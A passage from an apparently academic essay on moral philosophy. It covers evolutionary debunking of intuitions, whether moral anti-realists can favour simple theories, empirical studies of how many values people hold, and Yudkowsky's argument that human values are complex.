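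The distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas also failed. In a case from Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. You can save them only by pushing the tray, which will swing round and kill a bystander. The dilemma is personal by Greene's definition, yet Kamm thinks pushing the tray is permissible. Greene later accepted that the definition was wrong. Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the original dilemmas. A majority thought that only about a quarter of the personal ones set a consequentialist option against a deontological one. A deontological option respects a duty or prohibition even when breaking it would do more good.

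Follow-up studies gave the theory mixed support. People who had just watched a comedy clip were more willing to push the stranger than people who had watched a dull documentary. Patients with damage to a brain region associated with emotion also gave more consequentialist answers, but their injuries extended to a region associated with reasoning. A distracting mental task slowed consequentialist answers, as Greene had predicted. His theory also seemed to predict that the task would make those answers less common, but it didn't. Berker still thinks the brain activity suggests that something like the theory may be true.

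Berker's main objection would apply even if the experiments had been perfect. If Singer and Greene say we should distrust judgements that come from emotion, they need to argue for it, because many philosophers think emotions help us recognise what matters. It isn't enough to call emotions quick and unreliable shortcuts, because we can identify a shortcut's mistakes only if we already know the right answers. If they argue instead that people are responding to something irrelevant, such as how close they are to the victim, the conclusion depends on a moral judgement about what is relevant, and Berker thinks the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument.

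Singer seems to argue in the second way. He says it makes no moral difference that someone killed in a way that was possible a million years ago. We could agree with him without seeing a brain scan. But Berker's objection may go slightly too far. The irrelevance of closeness counts against our reaction to the footbridge case only if we are reacting to closeness. Psychologists can help find out whether we are, probably with ordinary surveys that change one feature of the story at a time.

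### Where the debunking stops

Sidgwick thought that reason supported two conflicting principles, that each person should pursue his own good and that each person should pursue everyone's good equally. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that we can resolve the conflict in favour of impartiality. Evolution explains why we favour ourselves and our relatives, since genes that encourage this are more likely to spread. It doesn't seem to explain the impartial principle, which they call universal benevolence. They think we grasp that principle through reason, a general ability that was useful to our ancestors in other ways.

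One difficulty is that evolution doesn't explain pure egoism very well either. Crisp (2025), in a reply also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that natural selection should have produced creatures who care most about themselves and their families but also somewhat about others. A pure egoist differs from such creatures, just as a utilitarian does. Crisp now has doubts about egoism, but mainly for other reasons, such as uncertainty about whether anyone has a self that lasts over time.

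Andes (2019) argues in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that benevolence is open to debunking as well. One reason is that we may have reached it by extending our concern for a few people to everyone. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A visitor tells him that his grass is nothing special, and that if he is going to count any, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting some of it is pointless, so is counting all of it. In the same way, if evolution discredits our concern for our families, reasoning that extends this concern to strangers can't make it credible again.

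Pain poses a more serious problem for a hedonist. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, observes that the principle of benevolence is empty without an account of what is good for people. A hedonist's account rests on pleasure and pain, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad. The philosopher Sharon Street asks us to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. It would have left very few descendants. Kahane concludes that if evolution debunks our partiality towards our families, it also debunks our belief that suffering is bad.

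The hedonist could say that evolution made us believe pain is bad, but reason independently confirms it. A parent can say the same about her duty to her child. The hedonist's best reply is probably Hewitt Rawlette's view that we are directly aware of pain's badness when we feel it. Kahane answers that we might be directly aware that we are in pain and what it is like, while evolution still explains our belief that it is bad. Many people will find it hard to separate what pain is like from its badness. But a woman who sees her daughter fall into a river may find it just as hard to doubt that she has a special reason to jump in.

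Street and Richard Joyce go much further than Singer, with arguments that could apply to all our moral beliefs. Darwin remarked that if people had evolved to live like bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If moral truth is independent of our attitudes, and evolution shaped those attitudes without regard to it, we seem to have no reason to trust any of them. Such an argument doesn't help a hedonist, who needs to keep at least one belief about value.

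Kahane doubts that evolution directly explains every value, because people's values differ so much between and within cultures. If it explains some values more fully than others, we should trust a value less the more evolution explains it. But this doesn't help the hedonist. The belief that pain is bad would be one of the first we should doubt, while we might still be able to trust a belief that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation. Kahane thinks that someone who removed every evolutionary influence from his ethics would end up with a theory much stranger than utilitarianism.

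### Disgust, numbers and one's own child

Debunking is more convincing for some judgements than for others. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a story in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Singer reports that most people quickly said it was wrong. They mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, then remembered the contraception. Or they said the siblings might be hurt, although in the story they weren't. Many ended by saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was.

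The likely cause is an aversion to incest, which would have been useful because incest raises the risk of genetic disorders in any children. People's inability to explain their verdict doesn't discredit it, since a hedonist can't give a further reason why pain is bad. But Haidt's participants first gave reasons about harm. They apparently thought incest was wrong because it was harmful, and then kept the verdict after agreeing that there had been no harm. The objection that Julie and Mark took a foolish risk and were lucky is sensible, but it is also about harm, so it doesn't support the view that what they did was bad in itself.

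A different kind of error concerns numbers. Suppose a man reads that a charity can save one child's sight and decides to give £20. A month later, he reads about a scheme that could save the sight of two hundred children, and £20 again seems about right. He probably pictured one child each time. If he saw the two appeals side by side, he would be embarrassed to have treated them as equally important, and he wouldn't defend it. He already thinks that each child matters, so he doesn't need a new theory of value to correct himself.

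Utilitarians are right to insist on this correction, but it isn't an argument for monism. A pluralist who thinks honesty is good in itself should also think it worse to deceive two hundred people than one.

Greene suggested that we may be unmoved by starving children far away only because our ancestors could never have met anyone at that distance, and that this is a poor excuse for ignoring them. Kahane replies that we could treat distant and nearby children consistently either by caring about the distant ones or by ceasing to care about the nearby ones. Evolution explains our concern for nearby children too. Most of us would choose to care about both groups, because we are sure that the nearby children matter. That choice therefore depends on a judgement that we have decided to trust despite its evolutionary origin.

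Special concern for one's own child has an evolutionary explanation at least as good as the one for disgust at incest. We share more genes with our children than with our cousins. Singer quotes David Hume's remark that a man naturally loves his children more than his nephews and his nephews more than his cousins, and that our sense of duty follows the same order. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept Sidgwick's claim that it is "certainly not" self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others who depend on us equally. They allow that someone might justify a special duty to one's children, but not just by appealing to how strongly we feel it. Crisp agrees, but adds that universal benevolence needs the same kind of justification.

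Yet parents who learn about this explanation rarely conclude that they owe their children nothing special. They can also point to reasons that remain after we have explained the feeling. A mother has brought her daughter up, knows what she needs, and has led her to rely on her. Adoptive parents have the same reasons without sharing the child's genes. Even if the disposition evolved when most of the children people raised were their biological children, and extends to adopted children by accident, an adoptive mother can agree that genes have no moral importance and keep every reason she had.

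The evolutionary explanation may be a better reason to doubt how *much* more we should do for our own children. Suppose a father can spend £1,000 on a skiing trip for his son or on an operation to save another child's sight. If the trip seems obviously more important to him, he should suspect that love is distorting his judgement. He could then give his son's wishes less weight while still believing that he owes his son something special.

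### When disavowal is a gain

In 1907 the Oxford philosopher Hastings Rashdall argued that hedonistic utilitarianism was false because it couldn't explain the value of sexual purity. Few moral philosophers would now regard that as a serious failing. Bentham had argued in about 1785, in an essay he never published, that sex between men did no harm that could justify punishing it. Parliament did not begin to legalise it in England until 1967. Bentham's theory counted his contemporaries' disgust only as a feeling, which helped him see a mistake that most of them missed.

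Giving up purity as a value was a gain, but it did not require accepting hedonism. Reformers could also object that the law kept couples apart and sent people to prison for private choices, and these objections appeal to love and freedom as well as to happiness. A pluralist can therefore reject purity and keep everything else on Frankena's list.

Rashdall might have called the change a loss, and we shouldn't assume that every change in moral opinion is an improvement. We need a reason to distrust the old judgement that doesn't just restate our preference for the new one. Singer suggests that people who no longer accept Christianity as a moral authority may keep intuitions they learned from Christian parents and teachers. If such a person finds that her only reason for valuing purity was a religious belief she has given up, she has a reason to distrust that intuition. An evolutionary or historical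 explanation isn't enough by itself, because the values we want to keep have such explanations too.

A critic must also apply the same standard to the value he favours. Nietzsche would have seen Singer's utilitarianism as a leftover from Christian morality. If a Christian origin is enough to discredit a belief about sex, it may also discredit the belief that we should care equally about the weak. Singer can answer that he has other reasons for impartiality, but then he has to let his opponents look for other reasons for their beliefs too.

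Finally, the judgement should weaken when the person who holds it learns its cause. The feeling may persist, as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer after we have measured both, so the test is whether she still believes the judgement. Losing that belief isn't enough by itself to explain the judgement away, since she may have given way to social pressure or to the appeal of a simple theory. But if she believes it as firmly as before, and has found no other reason to distrust it, a critic has not given her much reason to drop it.

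Suppose a hedonist tells the woman at the bedside that she values honesty for its own sake only because lies usually cause trouble. If she thought this over and no longer believed her friend should have had an honest answer, she would have reason to give up the value. If she still believed it, the hedonist would need an argument that didn't depend on where the belief came from, because his own belief that hurting her friend was bad has an equally good causal explanation.

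## Whether the answer depends on moral realism

A scientist measuring how far a spring stretches can fit a straight line to readings that don't quite fall on it, because the spring behaves in some definite way and her ruler might be slightly off. A philosopher who gives up a firm judgement about promises because it conflicts with a simpler theory seems to be reasoning in the same way. But if there are no moral facts, the theory can't be more accurate than her judgement, and it is hard to see why she should change her mind.

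In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Michael Zhao argues that a moral anti-realist may have no good reason to engage in what he calls radical moral theorizing. Philosophers who theorize this way often sacrifice fit with ordinary judgements for theoretical virtues, the other features they count in a theory's favour. Zhao discusses three of these virtues. A set of principles is consistent if it produces no contradictions, simple if it contains few principles and few basic moral concepts, and deep if its principles are far enough removed from particular cases to explain them. Utilitarianism does well on all three, while Ross's list of separate duties is less simple and less deep but fits ordinary judgements better.

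Zhao uses "moral realism" broadly, for the view that there are moral truths in a demanding sense of "truth". These truths may depend on people's minds, so someone who thinks cruelty is wrong because people would condemn it after full reflection can be a realist in his sense. Anti-realists include error theorists, who think all moral claims rest on a false presupposition, and non-cognitivists, who think calling cruelty wrong expresses an attitude towards it rather than describing a fact.

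### Counting the possible patterns

Realists can defend simplicity with the kind of argument Elliott Sober used about the two identical essays. Physicists prefer to explain falling apples and orbiting planets by one force rather than two, because a single cause makes the match between them much less surprising. Zhao applies this to morality. Suppose it is wrong to injure people, to break promises and to leave kindness unreturned. A pluralist says that each act breaches a separate duty, whereas on a unitary hypothesis all three are wrong because they share some feature, such as causing suffering.

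If there are *n* possible duties and each may or may not be real, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of moral facts, and only one of them matches the actual facts. A unitary hypothesis allows far fewer. If *m* features might be the one that matters, there are only *m* patterns. With ten possible duties and ten candidate features, pluralism allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns and the unitary hypothesis allows 10. If the patterns are equally likely on each hypothesis, the evidence favours the unitary one by:

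(1/10) ÷ (1/1,024) ≈ 102 to 1

Pluralism must therefore start out more than 102 times as plausible as its rival to remain the more plausible view. Zhao writes about duties, but we could count goods such as friendship and knowledge in the same way.

Both figures are open to question. The 1,024 patterns are equally likely only if each duty had an even chance of being real, independently of the others. If a pluralist had reason to give each duty an independent 90 per cent chance, the chance that all ten are real would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and the evidence would favour pluralism by about 3.5 to 1. She would need to base the 90 per cent on something other than the judgements she is trying to explain, or she would be counting them twice.

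The assumption that there are only ten features is harder to defend. "Causes suffering" is a feature, but so is "causes suffering or breaks a promise". If we allow enough artificial features like this, each of the 1,024 patterns will match some unitary hypothesis, and the advantage disappears. To keep to ten features, we have to exclude the artificial ones, and that already involves a preference for simplicity.

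The calculation also assumes that the unitary hypothesis fits all ten judgements and that none of them is mistaken. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Under pluralism, every possible set of ten judgements still has a chance of 1 in 1,024. If one of the ten features fits all our judgements and the others fit much worse, the unitary hypothesis is now ahead by about 36 to 1. Each judgement that conflicts with the best-fitting feature divides that lead by nine, leaving the hypothesis ahead by 4 to 1 after one conflict and behind by about 2 to 1 after two. If the chance of error is 1 per cent instead, two conflicts leave it behind by more than 100 to 1.

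So realism permits radical theorizing but does not require it. Zhao thinks a realist should theorize radically only if she expects the moral truth to be simple or lacks confidence in ordinary moral judgements. He uses this to explain why realists disagree. Naturalists, who think ethics describes part of the natural world, tend to expect simple explanations and welcome simple theories. Many non-naturalists do not expect simplicity and reject unified theories altogether. Ross kept the duties in his theory because he thought them as self-evident as mathematical axioms. Michael Huemer doubts that parsimony is evidence in philosophy, but he favours a revisionary ethics because he thinks many intuitions come from bias or from how a question is framed.

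A realist who thinks moral truth depends on human attitudes can use Zhao's argument too. But how simple she expects that truth to be should depend on what human minds are like, and human minds may not be simple.

### Quasi-realists and degrees of belief

Quasi-realists, most famously Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, are non-cognitivists who want to keep talking about moral truth. They treat "it is a fact that cruelty is wrong" as another way of saying "cruelty is wrong", which expresses disapproval. A quasi-realist might therefore drop the word "fact" from the argument and say only that injury, promise-breaking and ingratitude are more likely to all be wrong if the unitary hypothesis holds.

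Zhao doubts that this works, because the argument requires degrees of belief. The philosopher Michael Smith pointed out that disapproval varies only in strength, which already represents how serious we think a wrong is. A man may be certain that a small lie is slightly wrong, and unsure whether eating meat is very wrong. The strength of his disapproval can't represent both how serious he thinks each wrong is and how sure he is. Nicholas Makins has suggested that confidence in a moral claim is a lack of ambivalence about it. But the argument also requires confidence in one moral claim *given* another, and a reason why ambivalence should obey the rules of probability.

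Zhao allows that quasi-realists may find a way around these difficulties. They need one anyway, because people are plainly surer of some moral claims than of others, and often change their minds about one because of another. Quasi-realists who can explain this may also be able to use the argument for simplicity. Failing to explain it would be a bigger problem for them than being unable to use that argument.

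### Simplicity without moral facts

Anti-realists could value simplicity for practical reasons, since common-sense morality can be awkward to use. Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student who thinks both that he should join the resistance and that he should stay at home with his mother. People may also call the same policy safe when told it has a 90 per cent chance of success, but risky when told it has a 10 per cent chance of failure.

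Zhao replies that convenience is a strange reason for believing that one may kill a person to save five. Convenience also gives an anti-realist no way to decide how much fit to give up for simplicity. A realist can measure both by how much they raise the probability that a theory is true. Without a common measure, an anti-realist may be entitled to use simplicity only as a tiebreaker. Common sense isn't generally inconvenient, either. Most people know at once that they shouldn't push a stranger off a footbridge, even though philosophers still disagree about why. A hedonistic utilitarian, by contrast, may have to work out the consequences of many different acts.

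A moral reason for simplicity might come from Shelly Kagan's objection to what he calls dangling distinctions. These are distinctions that people treat as morally relevant even though no broader distinction explains why they matter. Kagan imagines a slaveholder who finds that skin colour explains his intuitions about when he must help someone who is being whipped, but finding this pattern does not justify it. An anti-realist might reject all such distinctions as unfair, which would leave her with fewer and deeper principles.

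But most people see nothing unfair in some unexplained distinctions, such as the one between friends and strangers. They are also likely to doubt a general ban on unexplained distinctions before they doubt that drowning a man is worse than failing to rescue him. And nobody can obey the ban completely, because explanations have to stop somewhere. Kagan, a consequentialist, doesn't explain the distinction between producing the most good and producing less. If one unexplained distinction is acceptable, an anti-realist needs a reason to think that ten are worse, and the obvious reason is the preference for simplicity that she was trying to justify.

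Finally, an anti-realist might just like general principles. Jonathan Bennett explained his own taste for them by his wish to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao thinks this is a poor basis for telling other people what to do. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park, one person shouldn't insist on watching a film, and it would be worse to let a liking for tidy theories lead us to condemn people who refuse to kill one person to save five. This seems right about duties but less convincing about an account of the good that someone applies only to herself, since a woman who decides to live for pleasure because she likes simplicity isn't imposing anything on anyone.

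Anti-realists can still revise their moral views on a small scale, for instance when a conflict becomes unmanageable or when they find they don't endorse a distinction they have relied on. But if Zhao is right, a monist who denies moral facts can't ask people to stop valuing friendship and knowledge for their own sake just because that would make his theory simpler.

### What reflection could still offer

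The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up the same problem in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* (2023). His best guess is that ethics is a way of deciding what to do, not of mapping moral facts. He imagines someone who refuses to look for principles and does whatever seems reasonable in each case. Carlsmith concedes that any curve drawn through her decisions would be overfitted, but asks "who cares?" On the anti-realist's view, there is no moral truth that a simpler curve could match more closely.

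But he doesn't think she can ignore consistency. Nobody can always give everyone equal consideration and also be especially helpful to friends, however free she is to choose her values. His main example comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different individuals exist. With some illustrative numbers for well-being, it goes like this:

| World | Who lives there | Total | Average |
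|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 people at 100 | 500 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 5 people at 101, and 1,000 lizards at 1 | 1,505 | about 1.5 |
| Z | The same 5 people and 1,000 lizards, all at 2 | 2,010 | 2 |

A+ seems better than A, because the five people gain and the lizards have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because its total and average are higher and everyone is equal. If "better than" is transitive, Z is therefore better than A, which most people find absurd. Someone can dismiss the argument and still prefer A, but she can't also keep all the principles that led to this conclusion.

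She might decide to keep cyclic preferences. The usual objection is that she would then pay to swap A for A+, A+ for Z, and Z for A, and end up where she started with less money. Carlsmith finds this argument less appealing than he once did. Such trades are rare, and she can often see them coming and refuse. To remove the cycle, she would also have to give up something she cares about, which may be a greater loss than the money.

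In a second essay, Carlsmith says he does ethics because it helps people understand what they are doing with their lives and take responsibility for it. Suppose a woman eating pork chops hears about a man who keeps his dog in a cramped metal crate and plans to slit its throat and eat it. She is horrified, then remembers that farmers treat many pigs in much the same way, but thinking about the pigs does not upset her.

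She could shrug and go on eating, or she could look for the pattern in her reactions. Perhaps she responds to soft fur, but then she imagines a hippo in the crate and is horrified again. Eventually she finds that she cares about whichever animals her culture has taught her to care about. She can accept that description, but she now knows she would have gone along with cruelty to dogs if she had grown up somewhere that approved of it. She may think about the dog again, decide that its suffering was what mattered, and put down the pork chop. For Carlsmith, her choice helps to settle what she values, even if she never comes to feel much for pigs.

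She has overruled a reaction that she still has, which is a bigger revision than a tie-break would allow. She rejected "I care about the animals my culture favours" because she didn't want to live by it, not because the alternative was simpler. It is about as simple as "I care about suffering", and it fits her reactions better.

Someone who reflects in this way may find one concern behind her reactions or several. Carlsmith thinks people lose something when they say only that their values are a mess, since a total utilitarian at least knows what she is working for. But he warns against simplifying oneself to be easier to describe, and suggests that many total utilitarians are mistaken about what they care about. He also admits that self-examination is one value among others and competes for time with things like jogging.

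A simpler reason for anti-realists to do ethics, suggested by one reader of the first essay, is that they might be wrong. A woman who thinks there is a one in four chance that moral facts exist has some reason to care which theory matches them. But if she follows that theory and there are no moral facts, she may give up things she loves for nothing.

### Promoting only utility

Spencer Greenberg and Amber Dawn Ace criticise people who deny objective moral truth but still try to promote only utility, meaning everyone's happiness minus everyone's suffering. They have in mind effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of improving others' lives. In a poll Greenberg ran on Twitter, more than half of the effective altruists who answered said they were not moral realists. His own philosophy, Valuism, encourages people to recognise everything they value for its own sake and to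 balance those values.

He doubts that anyone values only utility. He asks whether you would let someone you love suffer terribly for a 1 per cent chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. On average the gamble spares 1.01 people, so someone who valued only utility should take it. He also asks whether you would prefer a world of tiny, mindless robots having orgasms to a slightly less happy world of intelligent beings pursuing their goals. He has heard effective altruists try hard to justify seeking the truth by the happiness it brings, when he thinks they simply care about truth. If he is right, they are suppressing one of their own values.

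He adds that people who deny their other values often burn out. His evidence is his observations of people he knows and one published personal account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is or whether the theory causes it.

Greenberg's most ambitious charge is that the position is usually incoherent. A realist can say that she values many things but has a duty to promote only happiness. Greenberg asks what an anti-realist, who denies that there are such duties, can mean by saying that she "should" ignore everything else she values. One commenter replied that anti-realist philosophers have several answers. People value things in different ways, and a person may endorse only some of her values, so it could make sense for her to act only on those. Greenberg answered that he was discussing what effective altruists actually believe, and that few of those he had met used such arguments.

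The commenter seems right that the position needn't be incoherent. Carlsmith describes someone who feels less for distant strangers than for people nearby but decides to give them the same weight, and who could rightly say that she cares about them equally. But she can treat everyone equally without caring only about their happiness. If she also disowns her concern for friendship and truth, she needs a reason based on her own values, because she can't say that the evidence favours a simpler theory.

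### What people value and what they are told is good

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), the artificial intelligence researcher John Wentworth suggests that people often confuse their own values with what others have told them to value. He thinks we can find our values by imagining things and noticing which produce a feeling of yearning, which he calls "yumminess". For him these include a night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. By contrast, he learned about goodness from parents, teachers, books and films that told him not to steal and not to pick his nose. He calls goodness a "memetic egregore", roughly a body of ideas that people pass on to one another and that can seem to have aims of its own.

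Goodness and a person's own values overlap, especially in love, but they can also conflict. A gay man in a hostile society may feel ashamed of his desires without losing them. Wentworth advises people to follow their own values, though not carelessly. He imagines a man called Albert who rejects goodness, does whatever appeals to him at the time, and ends up friendless, broke or in prison. Albert should first have checked which parts of goodness would help him get what he wanted in the long run.

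Several readers objected that goodness mainly protects other people from Albert. One argued that we can't rely on people's feelings to make them decent, since many societies have gloried in conquest and kept slaves. Wentworth's *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (johnswentworth, 2025) compares this objection with the claim that people need religion to keep them from stealing and killing. An atheist can oppose murder without accepting the whole Bible, and Wentworth thinks we can likewise keep the useful parts of goodness without the rest. A reader asked how anyone would pick out those parts, since a set of ideas has to compete with others to survive, and being good may not be enough for that.

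Another difficulty is that people absorb many of their values from others. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a twelve-year-old girl who loves a style of dress she copied from older teenagers. Her enthusiasm is real, and she would be insulted to hear that it wasn't hers. Wentworth agreed that the style is one of her values if it excites her in itself, wherever she got the idea. But his two categories then overlap, because one is about how a value feels and the other about where it came from. A commenter compared this to dividing computers into laptops and those that run Unix.

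The most disturbing objection concerns a sadist who longs to torture animals and has learned from everyone around him that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist might want to hold back to keep his friends. He also accepted that if nearly all people enjoyed torturing animals, they should do so by their own values. An anti-realist can consistently say this and add that she would try to stop them. But she gives up a lot by holding this view, since she can't say that the torturers would be missing something.

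His test also seems to leave out values that people hold without any yearning. One reader values helping sick friends, although the thought of doing their shopping only annoys him. Wentworth might say that the shopping is a means to something the reader does yearn for, such as a friend's recovery. This is harder to say about the woman who told her dying friend that his brother wasn't coming. She probably didn't yearn to tell him and may not have looked forward to any result, but she thought he should have an honest answer.

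Another commenter compared the gay man with a heroin addict whose society condemns heroin. Both want something that the people around them call bad, so Wentworth's distinction seems to treat them alike. The commenter thought they differ because the addict really does want to be rid of his craving, while the gay man is mistaken in thinking that he wants to be rid of his desires. In reply to someone else, Wentworth said that people usually have reason to avoid letting heroin or an idea overwrite their values, but no particular reason to undo the change once it has happened, a claim many addicts would dispute.

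But if what matters is what a person wants to want, a committed utilitarian may also pass the test. She may love her family and be curious about the world, yet sincerely wish she cared only about the general happiness. An anti-realist can't appeal to a moral fact to show her that she is wrong. He can still ask whether she formed that wish after considering what she would lose, or picked it up from people whose approval she wanted, as the gay man picked up his shame.

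## How many values people have, and what leaving one out costs

A woman who decides to care only about the general happiness gives up whatever else she valued. How much she gives up depends on how many separate values she had and on how they worked together. A man who stops liking liquorice will hardly notice, while losing the ability to recognise faces, also a single loss, would affect nearly everything he does with other people. So the claim that people have many irreducible values is separate from the claim that losing one of them would be a disaster.

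Psychologists have studied how many values people have by asking them what matters to them. Most of the writing on what happens when one is left out comes from people who worry about artificial intelligence and ask what a powerful machine would do if its designers told it about only some of the things people care about. Their claims about value are worth examining even if nobody builds such a machine, because a philosopher's principle can omit a value just as a designer's instructions can.

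### Asking people what matters to them

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed one of the most widely used theories of what people value. He thinks values are responses to three universal needs: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the need for groups to survive and do well. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* lists his ten original values, which are conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence.

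Schwartz later divided these into 19. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz and colleagues tested the longer list on 6,059 people, in 15 samples from ten countries, and found that their answers supported the 19 distinctions. The revised questionnaire has 57 short statements, three for each value, about an imaginary person of the respondent's own gender, such as "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how much they resemble this person on a six-point scale. If people who give one statement about nature a high rating also tend to rate the other two highly, but not especially the statements about tradition or wealth, the researchers have some reason to treat caring for nature as a separate value.

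Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed answers to this questionnaire from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. The questionnaire reliably measured 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of the groups.

The exact number of values is less meaningful than it seems. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other, and *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* describes them as "non-discrete" parts of a continuum, so the count depends partly on where researchers divide it. It also depends on the questionnaire. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, researchers using a shorter, 21-statement version could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring pairs. A rival theory in *An Empirical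 Comparison of Human Value Models* has six types of value. Results also vary between places. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that researchers have validated Schwartz's theory in more than 80 countries, but that results from Chinese samples have been inconsistent.

Finding six, seven or nineteen values is compatible with monism, because people could value all of them for the sake of one. Suppose Anna gets most of her pleasure from walking in the woods and Ben gets most of his from winning at chess. Their answers would separate nature from achievement even if each of them cared about these things only for the pleasure. The questionnaire measures how important something is to a person, not whether it would still be important if it brought her nothing else. Rowland's survey about Boris, which held happiness fixed, came closer to testing that. Such studies cover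 only one or two values at a time, but they are better evidence about final value than the much larger surveys.

### Several moral foundations, or one idea of harm

Research on moral judgement has produced a similar dispute. Jonathan Haidt, who wrote the story about Julie and Mark, developed moral foundations theory with Jesse Graham and others. According to its best-known version, people's moral judgements draw on five separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and colleagues published a revised questionnaire that splits fairness into equality and proportionality, roughly the idea that people should get out what they put in. In their main test, answers from 3,902 people in 19 populations fitted six foundations.

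In "Sentimentalist Pluralism" (2008), the philosophers Michael Gill and Shaun Nichols use existing research of this kind to argue that people typically follow several moral rules, that these rules exist because people have various emotions, and that several such rules *should* guide people's judgements. The first two claims are plausible. The third is harder to defend against a reformer like Bentham, who would agree that his contemporaries had many moral feelings but deny that every one of them deserved a rule.

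Kurt Gray, an American psychologist, thinks the foundations are all versions of perceived harm. In his view, people judge an act wrong when they perceive someone harming a vulnerable victim, and the more harm they perceive, the worse they think the act is, even if the harm isn't real. A man who thinks burning a holy book is wrong may believe that it damages souls or the community, while his neighbour thinks it harms no one.

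Haidt's participants said Julie and Mark had hurt nobody but still called what they did wrong, which seems to count against Gray. Gray replies that people don't really believe such stories are harmless. In a 2014 paper, Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward reported that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to see a victim in supposedly harmless wrongs. If people invented victims afterwards to justify a verdict, we would expect them to see fewer when they had less time.

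In his most recent work, including the book *Outraged* (2025), Gray uses this account to explain political disagreement. He thinks liberals and conservatives share a concern about harm but make different assumptions about who is most vulnerable to it. Two people may disagree about abortion, for example, because one is thinking mainly of the fetus and the other mainly of the woman.

Even if Gray is right, it wouldn't follow that people have only one value. To harm someone is to make things worse for her, so what a person counts as harm depends on what he thinks is good for people. Someone who thinks Kagan's deceived businessman was harmed, though he never felt it, values something besides pleasant experience. "Harm", like "well-being", may then be one word for several different things. Gray's theory is also about what people condemn, and much of what they value, such as learning the cello,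 has little to do with condemning anyone.

### One process and many drives

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why evolution didn't make people care only about leaving descendants, since genes spread only by getting copied. People use contraception, eat sweets that do them no good and listen to Bach.

His answer is that animals had brains for millions of years before any of them could understand reproduction. An animal can't work out that eating fat now will help it survive the winter and breed in the spring, but it can enjoy fat, and animals that enjoyed it left more young. Animals came to enjoy sex, building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and discovering things in the same way, because each had tended to help their ancestors reproduce. When people became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already wanted. So evolution selected only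 for reproduction but left people with many separate desires, which he calls "a thousand shards of desire".

This explains well why people don't aim to have as many descendants as possible. It is less of a problem for a hedonist, because the essay describes each of these drives as a kind of reward. Perhaps evolution gave people a thousand sources of pleasure, and pleasure is still their only final good. To rule that out, we would have to show that people want some of these things apart from the pleasure, which is again the question the experience machine raises.

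The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* states the conclusion more precisely, as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because the program would have to contain nearly the whole record. The digits of pi look as irregular as the coin tosses, but a short program can calculate them. According to the wiki page, values are like the coin tosses, so no short rule would pick out what people care about.

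A longer article with the same title, *Complexity of value* (Yudkowsky, 2016), gives an example in which a woman asks a machine for worthwhile happiness. It suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When she explains that this isn't what she meant, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it suggests a person in a simulated world. She says that the person's friends should be real, and it asks what makes a friendship good. Each correction adds something the machine couldn't have worked out from her earlier ones.

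Yudkowsky also argues that we should expect this in advance, because most long strings of data can't be compressed. There are 1,024 times as many strings of 1,000 bits as there are of 990 bits, so only about one 1,000-bit string in a thousand could have a description exactly ten bits shorter than itself. But the things we try to explain are rarely a random selection from all possible strings. Newton's laws, for example, compress a large table of the planets' positions over a century very well. Whether human values can also be compressed depends on where they came from, so Yudkowsky's case depends mostly on the argument about evolution.

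Wei Dai, who suggested that simple theories can lead people to revise their own judgements, accepts that people have complicated motives but doubts that all of them reflect real values. If our real values are the ones we would keep in reflective equilibrium, many of these motives may turn out to be habits that we would drop. He gives his own boredom as an example. He often wishes he got bored less easily, so he sees no clear reason to count avoiding boredom among his values. Evolution explains why he gets bored, but that doesn't give him a reason to endorse the feeling.

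One reply is that some of our motives would probably survive reflection because they influence how we reflect. A father who reflects on his love for his daughter does so as someone who loves her, so he is unlikely to decide that he would be better off without that love. This seems true of love but less obviously true of boredom. Dai's objection shows that we can't count human values by counting our drives, but it doesn't show that those values are simple.

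The claim that the good is complex is also different from pluralism, the claim that there are several basic values. A hedonist has only one basic value, but a full statement of it would have to specify which physical states are pleasures, whether an exact copy of a happy mind doubles the good, and how to compare a brief ecstasy with a long contentment. The shortest such statement might run to hundreds of pages. A monist can therefore accept that the good is complex in Kolmogorov's sense, but his theory then loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

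### Nine digits out of ten

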